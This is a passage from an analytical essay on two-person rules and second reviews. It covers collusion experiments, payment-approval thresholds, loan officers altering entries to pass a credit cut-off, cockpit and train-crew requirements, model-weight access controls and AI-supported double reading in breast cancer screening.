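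The experiments also differed in whether partners could talk. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, tested this with 177 participants in a game where a bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it. Individual officials accepted about half of the bribes whether or not they could chat. Both accepted 25% of the time without chat, the rate expected if they decided independently, and 41% of the time with it. Talking therefore weakened the veto by making the officials agree more often, even though it didn't make them more willing overall to accept bribes.

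Horten's paper was a student project, and the players received snacks instead of money, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it fits Schikora's finding that the damage happened during discussion. The remedy would be an independent check, with one refusal enough to block the decision.

People also lie more readily when they do it together. In *The collaborative roots of corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi had one player roll a die in private and report the number to a second player, who then rolled and reported too. If the two reports matched, both players received that number in euros. Honest pairs would match one time in six. The pairs reported a match about 82% of the time, compared with about 55% for people who made both rolls alone. When a lie benefited only the other player, players reported matches about half as often as when it benefited both.

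This last comparison supports paying the two approvers differently. A second approver who gains nothing from the deal is less likely to collude, though many players still lied to help someone else.

### From laboratory games to workplaces

In these games, the experimenter supplies each player with a partner who has been offered the same profit and can't report anyone. An employee who wants a colleague's help with a theft has to ask for it and risk being reported.

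Suppose a clerk could steal €50,000 alone without a two-person rule, but under the rule would need a colleague's approval and would keep only half. If the colleague refuses and reports the attempt, the clerk loses a job worth €200,000. Even if nobody would ever discover a successful theft, asking is worthwhile only if the clerk thinks the chance of being reported is below about 11%. The rule therefore deters theft even if half of the clerk's colleagues are dishonest, as long as the clerk can't tell which ones.

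The laboratory games leave out this deterrent, so they probably understate how well two-person rules work against a lone thief. They also leave out auditors and prosecutors. Schikora represented the risk of punishment as a fixed cost of 4 units, and in Horten's game the chance of detection was 0.3% per corrupt deal. In a real workplace, an accomplice might confess or inform on the others years later, and this risk grows with the number of people involved.

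Workplaces can also make collusion easier. Colleagues who have worked together for years know a lot about each other's honesty, and one can test the other with a small favour, such as approving a slightly irregular expense claim, before suggesting anything serious. A manager can pressure a subordinate to sign. In some offices, most people take bribes, and an employee who refuses is at risk. The experiments are probably a better guide to such offices, and to deals in which an outsider offers both officials money, than to ordinary theft.

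Changing the pairs makes it harder to build this kind of trust. In an experiment by Abbink (2004) with a similar game, bribery fell when officials and firms changed partners each round. But Berg's bank always paired each loan officer with the same risk manager, which let risk managers learn whose word they could rely on, and defaults still fell. Fixed pairs may be acceptable where the two people's interests conflict and the bank can see the results in its default rates, but they are riskier where both could profit and the loss might never be discovered.

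### Access to AI model weights

Some AI developers have adopted a two-person rule to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A person with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Prevention matters more than detection, as with a bank's letters of guarantee, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it required two-party authorisation for access to model weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. OpenAI described a similar requirement for approval by several people in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024).

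The rule guards against both a dishonest employee and an outsider who has taken over an honest employee's account. The outsider would need to control a second account or deceive its owner into approving the request. Deception may be easier, because nearly all access requests are genuine and approvers get used to granting them.

The approver's incentives usually don't oppose the requester's either. Both people work for the same company and may share a deadline. A security team that answers for leaks but not for delays would have a stronger reason to question a request, though like the risk managers it might refuse too often. The system could also choose the approver, which would make collusion harder.

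Approval also has to cover a specific action. If it gives an employee access to the weights for a week, the second person has no control over what the employee does in that time. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are very large, a thief with valid approval would need a long time to copy them out, which gives the company a chance to notice.

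## Fixed requirement, threshold or judgement

A fixed requirement beats discretion when the errors people don't suspect do enough harm to justify checking all the cases they feel sure about. It is also better when the first reviewer might be dishonest, because a dishonest reviewer won't ask for a check. Otherwise, an institution usually does better with a threshold that sends the most dangerous cases to a second person and leaves the rest to discretion.

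### Settling the question in advance

Lawmakers face a similar choice between setting a speed limit and forbidding driving at an unreasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, Kaplow (1992) calls a command a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if a court settles it afterwards. By this definition, "Every payment above €5,000 needs a second approval" is a rule, while "Get a second approval when the circumstances call for one" is a standard.

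A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to decide beforehand which cases are dangerous, but with a standard people have to decide this again in each case. On Kaplow's analysis, rules are therefore better suited to situations that come up often. If a clerk spends €1 worth of time deciding whether each payment needs a second look, a company with 9,821 payments spends about €9,800 on these decisions. A threshold that costs €20,000 to design would pay for itself after about 20,000 payments, provided that software applies it and selects cases as well as the clerks did. A hospital that performs a rare operation five times a year would never recover that cost.

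A rule can also be detailed. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats the precision of a command as separate from when someone settles its content. A company could require a second approval for payments above €5,000 to any supplier that has changed its bank account in the past month. This is much narrower than a rule for all payments, but it still leaves the clerk no choice. Some complaints about rigid rules are really about crude ones, and an institution can answer them by adding conditions. However, staff then have more to learn, and a dishonest clerk has more entries to falsify to avoid the second approval.

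Unlike a court applying a standard, which has no stake in the case, a first reviewer who decides whether to call a colleague is judging their own work. An auditor may review that decision later, but by then knows whether the payment went wrong. Staff who expect blame for every error they didn't flag may start asking for a second check on almost everything, and the company then has the extra work of a fixed requirement without having chosen one.

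### How far to trust the first reviewer

In the late 1970s, the economist Bengt Holmström developed a theory of delegation about a boss who knows less than an employee and doesn't entirely share the employee's aims. The boss can't verify what the employee knows, but can limit what the employee may do. The closer their aims, the more freedom the boss should allow.

On this view, a nurse who wants the patient to get the right dose can have wide discretion over when to call a colleague. A loan officer whose bonus depends on lending volume should have less, even if the officer knows the customer far better than anyone else at the bank. A common compromise is to limit the amount one person may approve, which lets employees use their knowledge where a bad decision would do limited damage.

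In 1997 Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone with the right to decide but no time to study the case will usually follow the person who has studied it. A second approver with ten cases a day may have real authority over them. If the same approver has 500 a day, the first reviewer has real authority, and about as much control as under discretion.

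In their model, close supervision can also make employees less careful. If the boss works out the best decision with probability E and then imposes it, the employee's own research affects the outcome only with probability 1−E. A boss who investigates nearly every case therefore leaves the employee little reason to prepare. Discretion gives the employee more reason to investigate, but this is dangerous unless the employee shares the institution's goals.

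### Errors nobody suspects

When a second check is discretionary, it can catch only the errors that the first reviewer suspects. In the payments example, the first reviewers approved 9,821 payments, of which 20 were wrong. Suppose they can choose when to ask for a second check, and do so for half of their wrong approvals and 10% of all their approvals. The second reviewer looks at about 980 payments, stops 8 of the 10 wrong ones among them and refuses about 10 good ones. If a check costs €5 and a wrong refusal costs €50, each wrong payment stopped costs about €675.

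Compared with discretion, a fixed requirement with an independent second reviewer would stop 8 more wrong payments, but it would take about 8,840 more checks and produce 88 more wrong refusals. Stopping each of those 8 payments would cost about €6,100, so the company should replace discretion with a fixed requirement only if a wrong payment costs more than that. The earlier break-even figure of €3,375 compared a fixed requirement with having no second reviewer. If a wrong payment costs €5,000, a fixed requirement is therefore better than no second reviewer but worse than discretion.

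The figure depends heavily on how well people sense their own mistakes. In each row of the table, first reviewers ask for a check on 10% of all approvals.

| Share of wrong approvals that first reviewers send for a check | Wrong payments stopped under discretion | Further ones stopped by a fixed requirement | Loss per wrong payment above which the fixed requirement is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16 | €3,040 |
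| 10% | 1.6 | 14.4 | €3,375 |
| 50% | 8 | 8 | €6,100 |
| 80% | 12.8 | 3.2 | €15,200 |

People whose doubts were no better than chance would be in the second row. First reviewers who steal are in the top row because they never ask for a check on the theft, so leaving the second check to their discretion is useless against them, however well it works for honest errors.

The second reviewer may also miss more of the errors that the first doesn't suspect, since the same forged invoice can fool both. If the second reviewer caught only 50% of the ten unsuspected errors instead of 80%, the break-even loss would rise from €6,100 to about €9,700.

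Before choosing a regime, a company could estimate the share of errors that first reviewers suspect. For a trial period, it would check every payment while first reviewers marked the ones they would otherwise have sent for a check. A single trial of 10,000 payments would give only a rough estimate. If first reviewers marked 10 of the 20 wrong approvals, the true share could plausibly be between 27% and 73%, and the break-even loss between about €4,200 and €11,200. Reviewers might also mark payments carelessly if they knew that someone would check all of them.

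### Waiting for a second person

The estimate of €5 per check applies only if a second reviewer is already working nearby. At night or at a small site, the institution may have to hire someone. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees after allowing for holidays and sickness. At €50,000 each, they cost €250,000 a year. If they check only 1,000 cases a year and have no other work, each check costs €250. At the error rates in the payments example, a wrong payment would then have to cost about €154,000 for a second approval to pay for itself.

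Five such sites could share one remote reviewer, which would lower the break-even loss to about €31,000. Checking payments remotely is easy because the remote reviewer can open the same documents as the first reviewer. Checking a syringe is harder because the remote reviewer sees only what the nurse holds up to the camera.

Delaying urgent payments adds another cost. If 1% of the approved payments are urgent and waiting for the second reviewer causes €500 of harm each time, the delays cost about €49,000. That is as much as all the checks cost, and it raises the break-even loss from €3,375 to about €6,400. Exempting urgent payments would avoid this cost. If errors were no more common among them, the exemption would let through only about one extra wrong payment in every 60,000.

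A fraudster who knows that emergencies are exempt from the second approval will make every request look urgent. The exemption also becomes a form of discretion if the first reviewer can declare the emergency. An institution can limit the damage by capping the amount that one person may release in an emergency, alerting a second person at once and having that person review the payment within hours. If the number of emergencies rises sharply after the rule begins, staff are probably using the exemption to avoid the second approval.

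### Getting under the threshold

A threshold avoids most of these costs by requiring a second check only where it matters most. If the loss from a wrong payment is the amount paid, and errors are equally common in payments of all sizes, the figures above suggest a threshold of about €3,375 for a company that allows no checks below it. The company could raise the threshold to about €6,100 if staff could still ask for checks below it and sensed half of their errors.

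Anyone who knows the threshold can try to stay below it. With a threshold of €6,100, a clerk can split an €18,000 payment into three of €6,000. The company's software can add up all payments to the same account over a month, though a thief could use several accounts. The company can also send a random sample of payments below the threshold to a second reviewer. If the sample is 5% and the reviewer catches 80% of the fraudulent payments in it, the reviewer has about a one in three chance of stopping at least one of ten fraudulent payments.

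Changing the information that decides whether a case passes is harder to detect than splitting a payment. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 consumer loan applications at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. Loan officers entered the customer's details, and software rated the application from 1 (best) to 24. The software automatically rejected applications rated worse than 14, a cut-off the bank tightened to 11 in January 2009. Loan officers couldn't overrule the software, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating.

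They had a financial reason to try, because their bonus could reach a quarter of their fixed salary and depended on the loans they made, not on how many borrowers defaulted. The bank also left their targets unchanged when it tightened the cut-off. In May 2009, one officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one notch too low. The officer then raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing rating. The application failed again when the officer corrected the debts to €19,000, so the officer put them back to €10,000 and made the loan.

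Officers requested an average of 1.83 ratings per application. The table shows that they tried harder when an application had just failed, and that the loans they tried hardest to get approved were riskier.

| | Cut-off at 14 (to December 2008) | Cut-off at 11 (from January 2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratings requested if the first rating only just passed | 2.09 | 1.93 |
| Average ratings requested if the first rating only just failed | 3.23 | 2.76 |
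| Defaults within a year among loans that only just passed, after one or two ratings | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| Defaults within a year among loans that only just passed, after more than two | 12.2% | 10.1% |

Some officers were surely correcting honest mistakes. But honest corrections should make ratings more accurate, so they would not explain why loans with several attempts defaulted more often than others with the same final rating. Customers with muddled paperwork might be riskier, but the gap in defaults appeared only at the cut-off, where an officer gained most from changing an entry. Berg and colleagues also found more defaults when officers changed entries quickly, and when they reduced a customer's debts or costs. Debts and costs are easier to falsify than income, since an officer can leave out a debt but may have to produce a payslip to support an income figure.

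The cut-off in this study decided whether the bank would lend at all. People have less reason to evade a threshold that only calls in a second person. At the mortgage bank discussed earlier, risk managers accepted about 80% of applications, so a loan officer who sent one for review had about a one in five chance of losing the fee. An automatic rejection makes that loss certain. The weaker motive may explain why altered entries made little difference to the results at the mortgage bank. A review threshold would attract more tampering if the second person refused most cases or took weeks to decide.

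The study suggests some safeguards. The bank's official system kept only the last attempt at rating an application, and few loan officers knew that one specialised database kept them all. A bank could store every attempt and send an application to a second person if the first attempt failed, whatever the final rating. Officers might then falsify the first entry, so it would help to base the threshold on information they can't change. Officers in the study made fewer attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on how they had used their accounts.

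### Germany's two votes for a loan

Germany has a fixed two-vote requirement for bank lending, but each bank defines which loans are exempt. Under the Minimum Requirements for Risk Management (MaRisk), issued by the financial supervisor BaFin, a loan needs one vote in favour from the department that deals with customers and one from a department independent of it. If the votes differ, the bank must refuse the loan or pass the decision to a higher level of management. One vote is enough for lending that the bank classes as less risky, typically standard consumer loans.

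The exemption is consistent with the cost condition. An afternoon of a second analyst's time may cost the bank several hundred euros, which is trivial for a €5 million loan but could exceed the profit on a €5,000 loan. But a bank that wants to grow quickly has a reason to class more of its lending as low-risk, so the supervisor has to check the classification as well as the votes.

Small loans can also add up to a large risk if they share a flaw. The applications that Berg and colleagues studied were for an average of only €13,700, but the bank granted 116,969 of them, worth more than a billion euros. Nobody checked each loan before the bank granted it. Risk managers later compared a random sample with the documents on file, which made it risky to invent a salary but was less likely to expose a missing debt. A second vote on every small loan would have been expensive, but reviewing only the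 applications that had failed at the first attempt would have cost much less.

### Pressure not to ask

Discretion works less well when people are busy, which is also when they make more mistakes. The Sydney nurses, for example, asked for optional checks less often while multitasking. Asking for a check interrupts a colleague, delays the work and means admitting doubt. A manager who complains about delays can discourage requests without forbidding them.

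An institution can make it easier to ask for a second check by naming a colleague on each shift whose job is to respond. It can also let anyone involved in a case call for one, so that a junior clerk who doubts a payment doesn't have to persuade the manager who approved it.

A fixed requirement protects people from this pressure, because nobody has to justify following it. The protection weakens if managers can waive the rule. If staff skipped the second check for a fifth of payments because they were in a hurry, and errors were twice as common in those payments as in the rest, a third of all errors would escape review. The company would do better to leave waivers to someone who doesn't need the payment to go out that day.

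Waivers can also last for decades. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, reports that the US aviation regulator has ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain business jets. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft. Some owners had presumably bought a jet or planned their business assuming they needed only one pilot. An expiry date would make a regulator review the case for a waiver before so many people came to depend on it.

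### Two people in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 4U9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Three days later, EASA, the European aviation regulator, recommended in *Authorised persons in the flight crew compartment* (2015) that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take "other equivalent mitigating measures". When one pilot went to the lavatory, a flight attendant would usually take their place in the cockpit.

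The flight attendant doesn't approve the pilot's decisions and usually can't fly the aircraft, but can open the door from the inside to let the other pilot back in. The rule therefore requires a second person to be present rather than a second approval. This example shows how regulators choose between a fixed requirement and discretion, but not how many errors a second reviewer would catch.

The recommendation also created risks. EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016) covers responses from 3,784 people and organisations in 56 countries. Those who saw additional risks most often mentioned harm to security. When a flight attendant takes a pilot's place, the crew must open a door that airlines reinforced to keep attackers out, and the attendant may not have gone through the same screening as a pilot. Respondents also mentioned distraction in the cockpit, more work and stress for the cabin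 crew, and unclear instructions for the flight attendant in the cockpit. Meanwhile, the cabin has one fewer attendant to deal with a fire or a sick passenger.

Individual pilots sent 86% of the answers. To keep them from dominating the result, EASA also analysed a smaller group of 268, made up of all the airlines, authorities and trade associations plus a sample of individuals. In this group, 165 thought the recommended measures were not effective and appropriate, and 81 thought they were. EASA warned that the survey might not be representative. The survey also measured opinions rather than accidents, and pilots had some reason to dislike a rule that treated them as a possible danger.

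In July 2016 EASA replaced the recommendation with a risk assessment by each airline. OPSGROUP (2016), an association of people who work in flight operations, reproduced the new text. Airlines were to consider how they screened pilots, how often staff left, whether pilots had access to psychological support and how well management could reduce such risks. They could then decide whether to require a second person in the cockpit. OPSGROUP found the guidance rather loose. It added that flight attendants often learned to open the cockpit door in a five-minute exercise and then forgot how, which would defeat the main purpose of having one there.

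EASA changed its position again in May 2026, when *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) once more recommended two authorised people in the cockpit throughout the flight. Its main reason this time was that a pilot might fall ill while alone. In 2024 a Lufthansa co-pilot lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. Europe had concentrated on psychological screening and support after the Germanwings crash, but these can't prevent every sudden illness.

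EASA also had more experience to draw on, because the United States, China and Japan require two people and some European airlines had kept the practice voluntarily. The regulators and airlines EASA consulted said the added risks did not outweigh the danger of a pilot being locked out. The bulletin gives no figures for either risk, so readers can't check this comparison. A precise comparison would be hard because lone-pilot disasters are very rare, while the swap adds a small risk on a great many flights.

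The new recommendation addresses many of the objections from 2016. Under it, airlines should keep the door open as briefly as possible, train the flight attendant to recognise an incapacitated pilot and keep the attendant out of the pilots' seats. The attendant should have more than a year's experience with the airline but shouldn't be one of the senior crew, who have to manage emergencies in the cabin. Flights with fewer than two cabin crew are exempt, as are aircraft with cockpit seats only for the pilots.

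The recommendation remains voluntary, but the default has changed. From 2016 an airline could assess its own risks and decide against a second person. Now it can leave one pilot alone only if it documents measures that are as safe as having two people present and the national authority accepts them.

### Two-person train crews in the United States

A binding rule from the US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) puts a similar burden of proof on railroads. *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) took effect that June and requires at least two crew members on most trains, usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor. Crews had shrunk from about five in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology improved, and some railroads had begun running trains with one.

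The federal appeals court ruling in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (Eleventh Circuit, 2026) traces the two-person train crew rule to the July 2013 disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. A train carrying crude oil with a one-person crew derailed there, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person rule in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019, saying its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. Another appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had not addressed the safety concerns most commenters had raised. The FRA then proposed a new rule, and more than 98.5% of about 13,500 comments supported it.

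The final rule has exceptions that depend on the size of the railroad and on what the train carries.

| Railroad and operation | What it must do to use a one-person crew |
|---|---|
| Small or medium-sized, with a one-person operation at least two years old when the rule took effect | Notify the FRA and adopt safety rules; it may carry hazardous materials |
| Small or medium-sized, new operation without hazardous materials | Notify the FRA and adopt safety rules |
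| Any railroad, new operation with hazardous materials | Obtain the FRA's approval |
| One of the largest freight railroads, any operation | Obtain the FRA's approval |

To get approval, a railroad must submit a detailed risk assessment. The FRA publishes the petition, takes comments for 60 days and normally decides within 120 days of receiving it. It grants the petition if one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. The railroad must then report each year on the operation's safety.

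Locomotives under the notification route need an alerter, a device that sounds alarms if the engineer stops operating the controls, then applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't respond. An alerter deals with a collapsed engineer almost as well as a second person would, because it can stop the train. A second person is harder to replace in a cockpit because an aircraft can't stop in flight. Even on a train, an alerter can't apply hand brakes when the train is parked, help after a derailment or move a train that is blocking an ambulance at a level crossing. The FRA expects railroads with one-person crews to plan for these situations.

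The evidence on each side is thin. The FRA acknowledged that it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits. It cited a rise in the rate of accidents caused by human error, from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles between 2013 and 2022. But most trains already had at least two crew members, so the rise doesn't show that one-person crews are more dangerous. The agency also cited a December 2013 accident at Casselton, North Dakota, in which a larger crew's quick action kept an oil fire from getting out of control. That case shows that extra people can help in an emergency, but not how often they do.

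Opponents of a two-person requirement have no better data than its supporters. The National Taxpayers Union, which filed a brief in support of the railroads, argues in its statement *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have run safely and that no substantial data show a need for two. But a catastrophe on the scale of Lac-Mégantic is so rare that a few railroads could run one-person trains for many years without one, even if the risk per train were twice as high. When neither side can prove its case, the default largely decides the outcome. The lack of evidence counted against a two-person rule in 2019, but under the 2024 rule it counts against any large railroad that wants to use one person.

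The Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. The court considered whether the agency had examined the relevant issues and explained its decision reasonably, a test that strongly favours the agency. It did not decide whether two people are safer than one. According to Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté*, the dissenting judge thought that the evidence did not justify a minimum crew and that the FRA had wrongly left out the wages railroads would have saved without the rule.

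Those wages are the main cost of the requirement. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, explains that the majority gave the railroads' estimates less weight partly because the FRA might approve one-person crews. This reasoning holds only if railroads can realistically get approval. If the agency refuses nearly every petition, they will bear the full cost, including wages for a second person on trains where an alerter and a good emergency plan would work as well.

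The ruling leaves the requirement in force. The Trump administration defended the requirement in court, although the previous administration had written it. The dispute may continue. Curley (2026) reported on 25 September, in *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*, that railroad industry groups had asked the full court to rehear the case.

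## Breast screening: a second reader for every scan or only for some

Many European breast screening programmes require two radiologists to read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although fewer than one woman in 100 who attends has cancer. Software can now rate how suspicious each scan looks, so a programme could send only the most suspicious ones to a second radiologist. Researchers in Sweden compared this approach with two readings for every scan in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, which is far better evidence than regulators had for two-person rules in cockpits or on trains.

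### How two readers settle a disagreement

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how double reading works in Germany. Two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a senior colleague in a consensus conference. The clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound, only if the suspicion remains. In some other programmes, a third radiologist decides, which is known as arbitration. In this setting, a missed cancer counts as a wrong approval, and the recall of a healthy woman counts as a wrong refusal.

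Both radiologists read every scan, whatever the other's opinion, and one radiologist's suspicion isn't final, unlike a refusal in the payments example. If both had to approve each recall, a radiologist who overlooked a tumour could overrule a colleague who had seen it.

The table compares these rules. The measured figures come from the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), and the calculated ones assume that the two radiologists err independently.

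| Who decides on a recall | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (measured) | 75% | 5% |
| Either of two radiologists (calculated) | 94% | 10% |
| Two radiologists who must agree (calculated) | 56% | 0.25% |
| Two radiologists, with discussion or a third reader if they disagree (measured) | 83% | 4% |

Settling disagreements prevents most of the extra false alarms that two readers would otherwise cause. At the 12 German sites that Eisemann's team studied, 11.8% of scans went to a conference for discussion, but the clinics recalled only 4.2% of women. Detection falls short of the calculated 94% partly because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. Doctors can also dismiss a real cancer during the discussion.

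The measured figures come from only three studies, all using X-ray film instead of today's digital images. A larger set of studies in the same review suggests that a second reader finds 37 more cancers per 100,000 scans and reduces interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, by 22%. There were 8% more false alarms with double reading in these studies, but the confidence interval runs from 2% fewer to 19% more, so it is unclear whether a second reader increases them. The European Commission's experts thought that a second reader did increase false alarms when both radiologists were very experienced, and that less experienced readers gained more from working in pairs. The nurses in the 2026 medication trial showed the opposite pattern.

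On the larger set of figures, finding one more cancer takes about 2,700 second readings and leads to about 12 more false alarms. A radiologist takes an average of 33 to 48 seconds to read a scan, so the extra readings take 25 to 36 hours. Not every early diagnosis saves a life, but the extra work and false alarms are modest when one does. The experts recommended double reading only conditionally. Ten of them called its benefits small and nine called them moderate.

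### The MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, the Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned women to have their scans read in one of two ways, and 105,915 remained in the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without software.

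In the other group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. Scans scored 1 to 9, about 90% of the total, went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images, but radiologists made the decision in every case.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which included cancers found within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the earlier scan, and others had not yet grown enough to see. The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research published between 2015 and 2025.

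| | Software, with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) |
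| Specificity: share of healthy women not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 36,886 fewer readings in the software group, a reduction of 44%, according to The Independent's *AI may be able to safely assess breast cancer scans*. This is close to the 45% reduction the rule should produce if ten in every 100 scans get a second reading, since those 100 scans would need 110 readings instead of the 200 needed under double reading.

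### How much the result proves

The trial tested whether the new system would increase interval cancers by more than 20% compared with double reading, a limit set beforehand. The ratio of the interval cancer rate under the new system to the rate under double reading was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the system passed. But the result is still compatible with an 18% increase, or about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

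It also does not establish that the software reduced interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that the software cut later diagnoses by 12%, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

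The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it came mainly from finding more cancers at screening. Even with as many interval cancers as the control group, the software group would have had a sensitivity of about 78%. Screening with software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore have appeared later or never caused symptoms. Most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the expert panel takes as a sign of real benefit. That is encouraging, but results from later screening rounds would be more convincing.

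MASAI also doesn't isolate the effect of removing a reader, because the radiologists in the software group had its scores and marks to help them. The marks may have helped single readers find more cancers, offsetting the loss of the second reader. A Korean study, AI-STREAM, makes this plausible. Korea normally uses one reader, and radiologists there found 13.8% more cancers with software than without it. To separate the two effects, a trial would need another group in which two radiologists read every scan with the software's help.

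All the MASAI results come from one country and one software product. The Swedish clinics recalled about 2% of women, half the German rate. Radiologists who recall a larger share of women might respond differently to the software's marks. A programme copying the system would have to check that it worked with its own radiologists and equipment.

### Which cancers the threshold leaves to one reader

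*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian scans, tested how Transpara scored women who turned out to have cancer. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had their scans read by only one radiologist.

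The risk is smaller than it sounds, because Norway already uses two readers and they had not caught these interval cancers. Removing the second reader does harm only when a cancer has a low score, the first radiologist misses it and the second would have found it. Suppose screening finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, as in MASAI's control group, and 12.9% of them score below 10. If a single radiologist missed a quarter of those, the programme would miss about 16 more cancers per 100,000 women. Radiologists in MASAI's software group found about 140 more per 100,000 than the control group, so the rest of the system could more than offset this loss.

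The radiologist also can't lower the score to avoid a second opinion, the way loan officers changed their customers' debts to get a passing rating. But the software's maker can change how it scores. The newer version in the Norwegian study gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, but did no better than the older version on interval cancers. After an update, a programme may therefore in effect be using a different threshold from the one researchers tested, even if the cutoff score is still 10.

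### Replacing the second reader with software

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, tested whether software could take the second radiologist's place for every scan. Two radiologists and the software read the same scans, and the radiologists did not see the software's assessment. Any of the three could send a scan to a consensus discussion. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

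One radiologist and the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. They would also have recalled 4% fewer women. The software alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, but the interval ran from 7% fewer to 4% more.

One reason for the good result may be that the software makes different mistakes from people. Capio S:t Göran, the hospital that ran the study, reported a later analysis in *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning*. Among recalled women, 2.5% had cancer when only the two radiologists had flagged the scan, compared with 34.2% when the software had flagged it too. Agreement between two radiologists was therefore weak evidence of cancer if the software had not flagged the scan. Radiologists have similar training and can find the same harmless shadow suspicious.

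But every radiologist in ScreenTrustCAD knew that a colleague was reading the same scan, so the study can't show whether they would read more or less carefully with only the software as a second reader. MASAI is better evidence on this because its radiologists read most scans without a colleague.

### Keeping both readers and adding software

In the German study, PRAIM, two radiologists continued to read every scan, and one or both could use software from the company Vara. The software labelled about 57% of scans "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% of scans to be normal, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists changed their minds 1,077 times after such a warning, and the recalls that followed led to 204 cancer diagnoses among about 261,000 women.

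The study covered more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that the software raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), without increasing recalls. But radiologists chose when to use it. Some read the "normal" scans with the new software and switched to their usual program for the difficult ones, which put more cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted increase was about 8%, so the larger figure depends on the statistical correction. Researchers from Vara took part in the study.

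More than half of the estimated increase came from cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have become dangerous, and treating those does harm without benefit. The 7.8% increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

PRAIM did not reduce the number of readings, but it estimated the effect of leaving scans labelled "normal" unread. Radiologists using the software had recalled 1,905 women with such scans and found 20 cancers. Skipping the scans would have spared about 1,885 women a false alarm but missed those 20 cancers. Detection would still have been an estimated 16.7% higher than without the software.

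The calculation may understate the number of cancers in these scans, because the label could have made radiologists less alert. They found 13 cancers per 100,000 "normal" scans when at least one of them used the software and 23 per 100,000 when neither did. The difference is barely statistically significant. Radiologists may also have moved doubtful scans to their usual program, which would produce the same difference.

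The next table compares the designs. The two rows for ScreenTrustCAD show what would have happened if the clinic had relied on those readers alone.

| Study and design | Initial readings by radiologists per scan | Change in cancers found (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI: software selects scans for a second reader and marks suspicious areas | 1.1 instead of 2 | +29% (+9% to +51%) |
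| ScreenTrustCAD: software replaces one of two readers | 1 instead of 2 | +4% (0% to +9%) |
| ScreenTrustCAD: software replaces both readers | 0 instead of 2 | −2% (−7% to +4%) |
| PRAIM: software supports two readers | 2 in both groups | +18% (+6% to +31%) |

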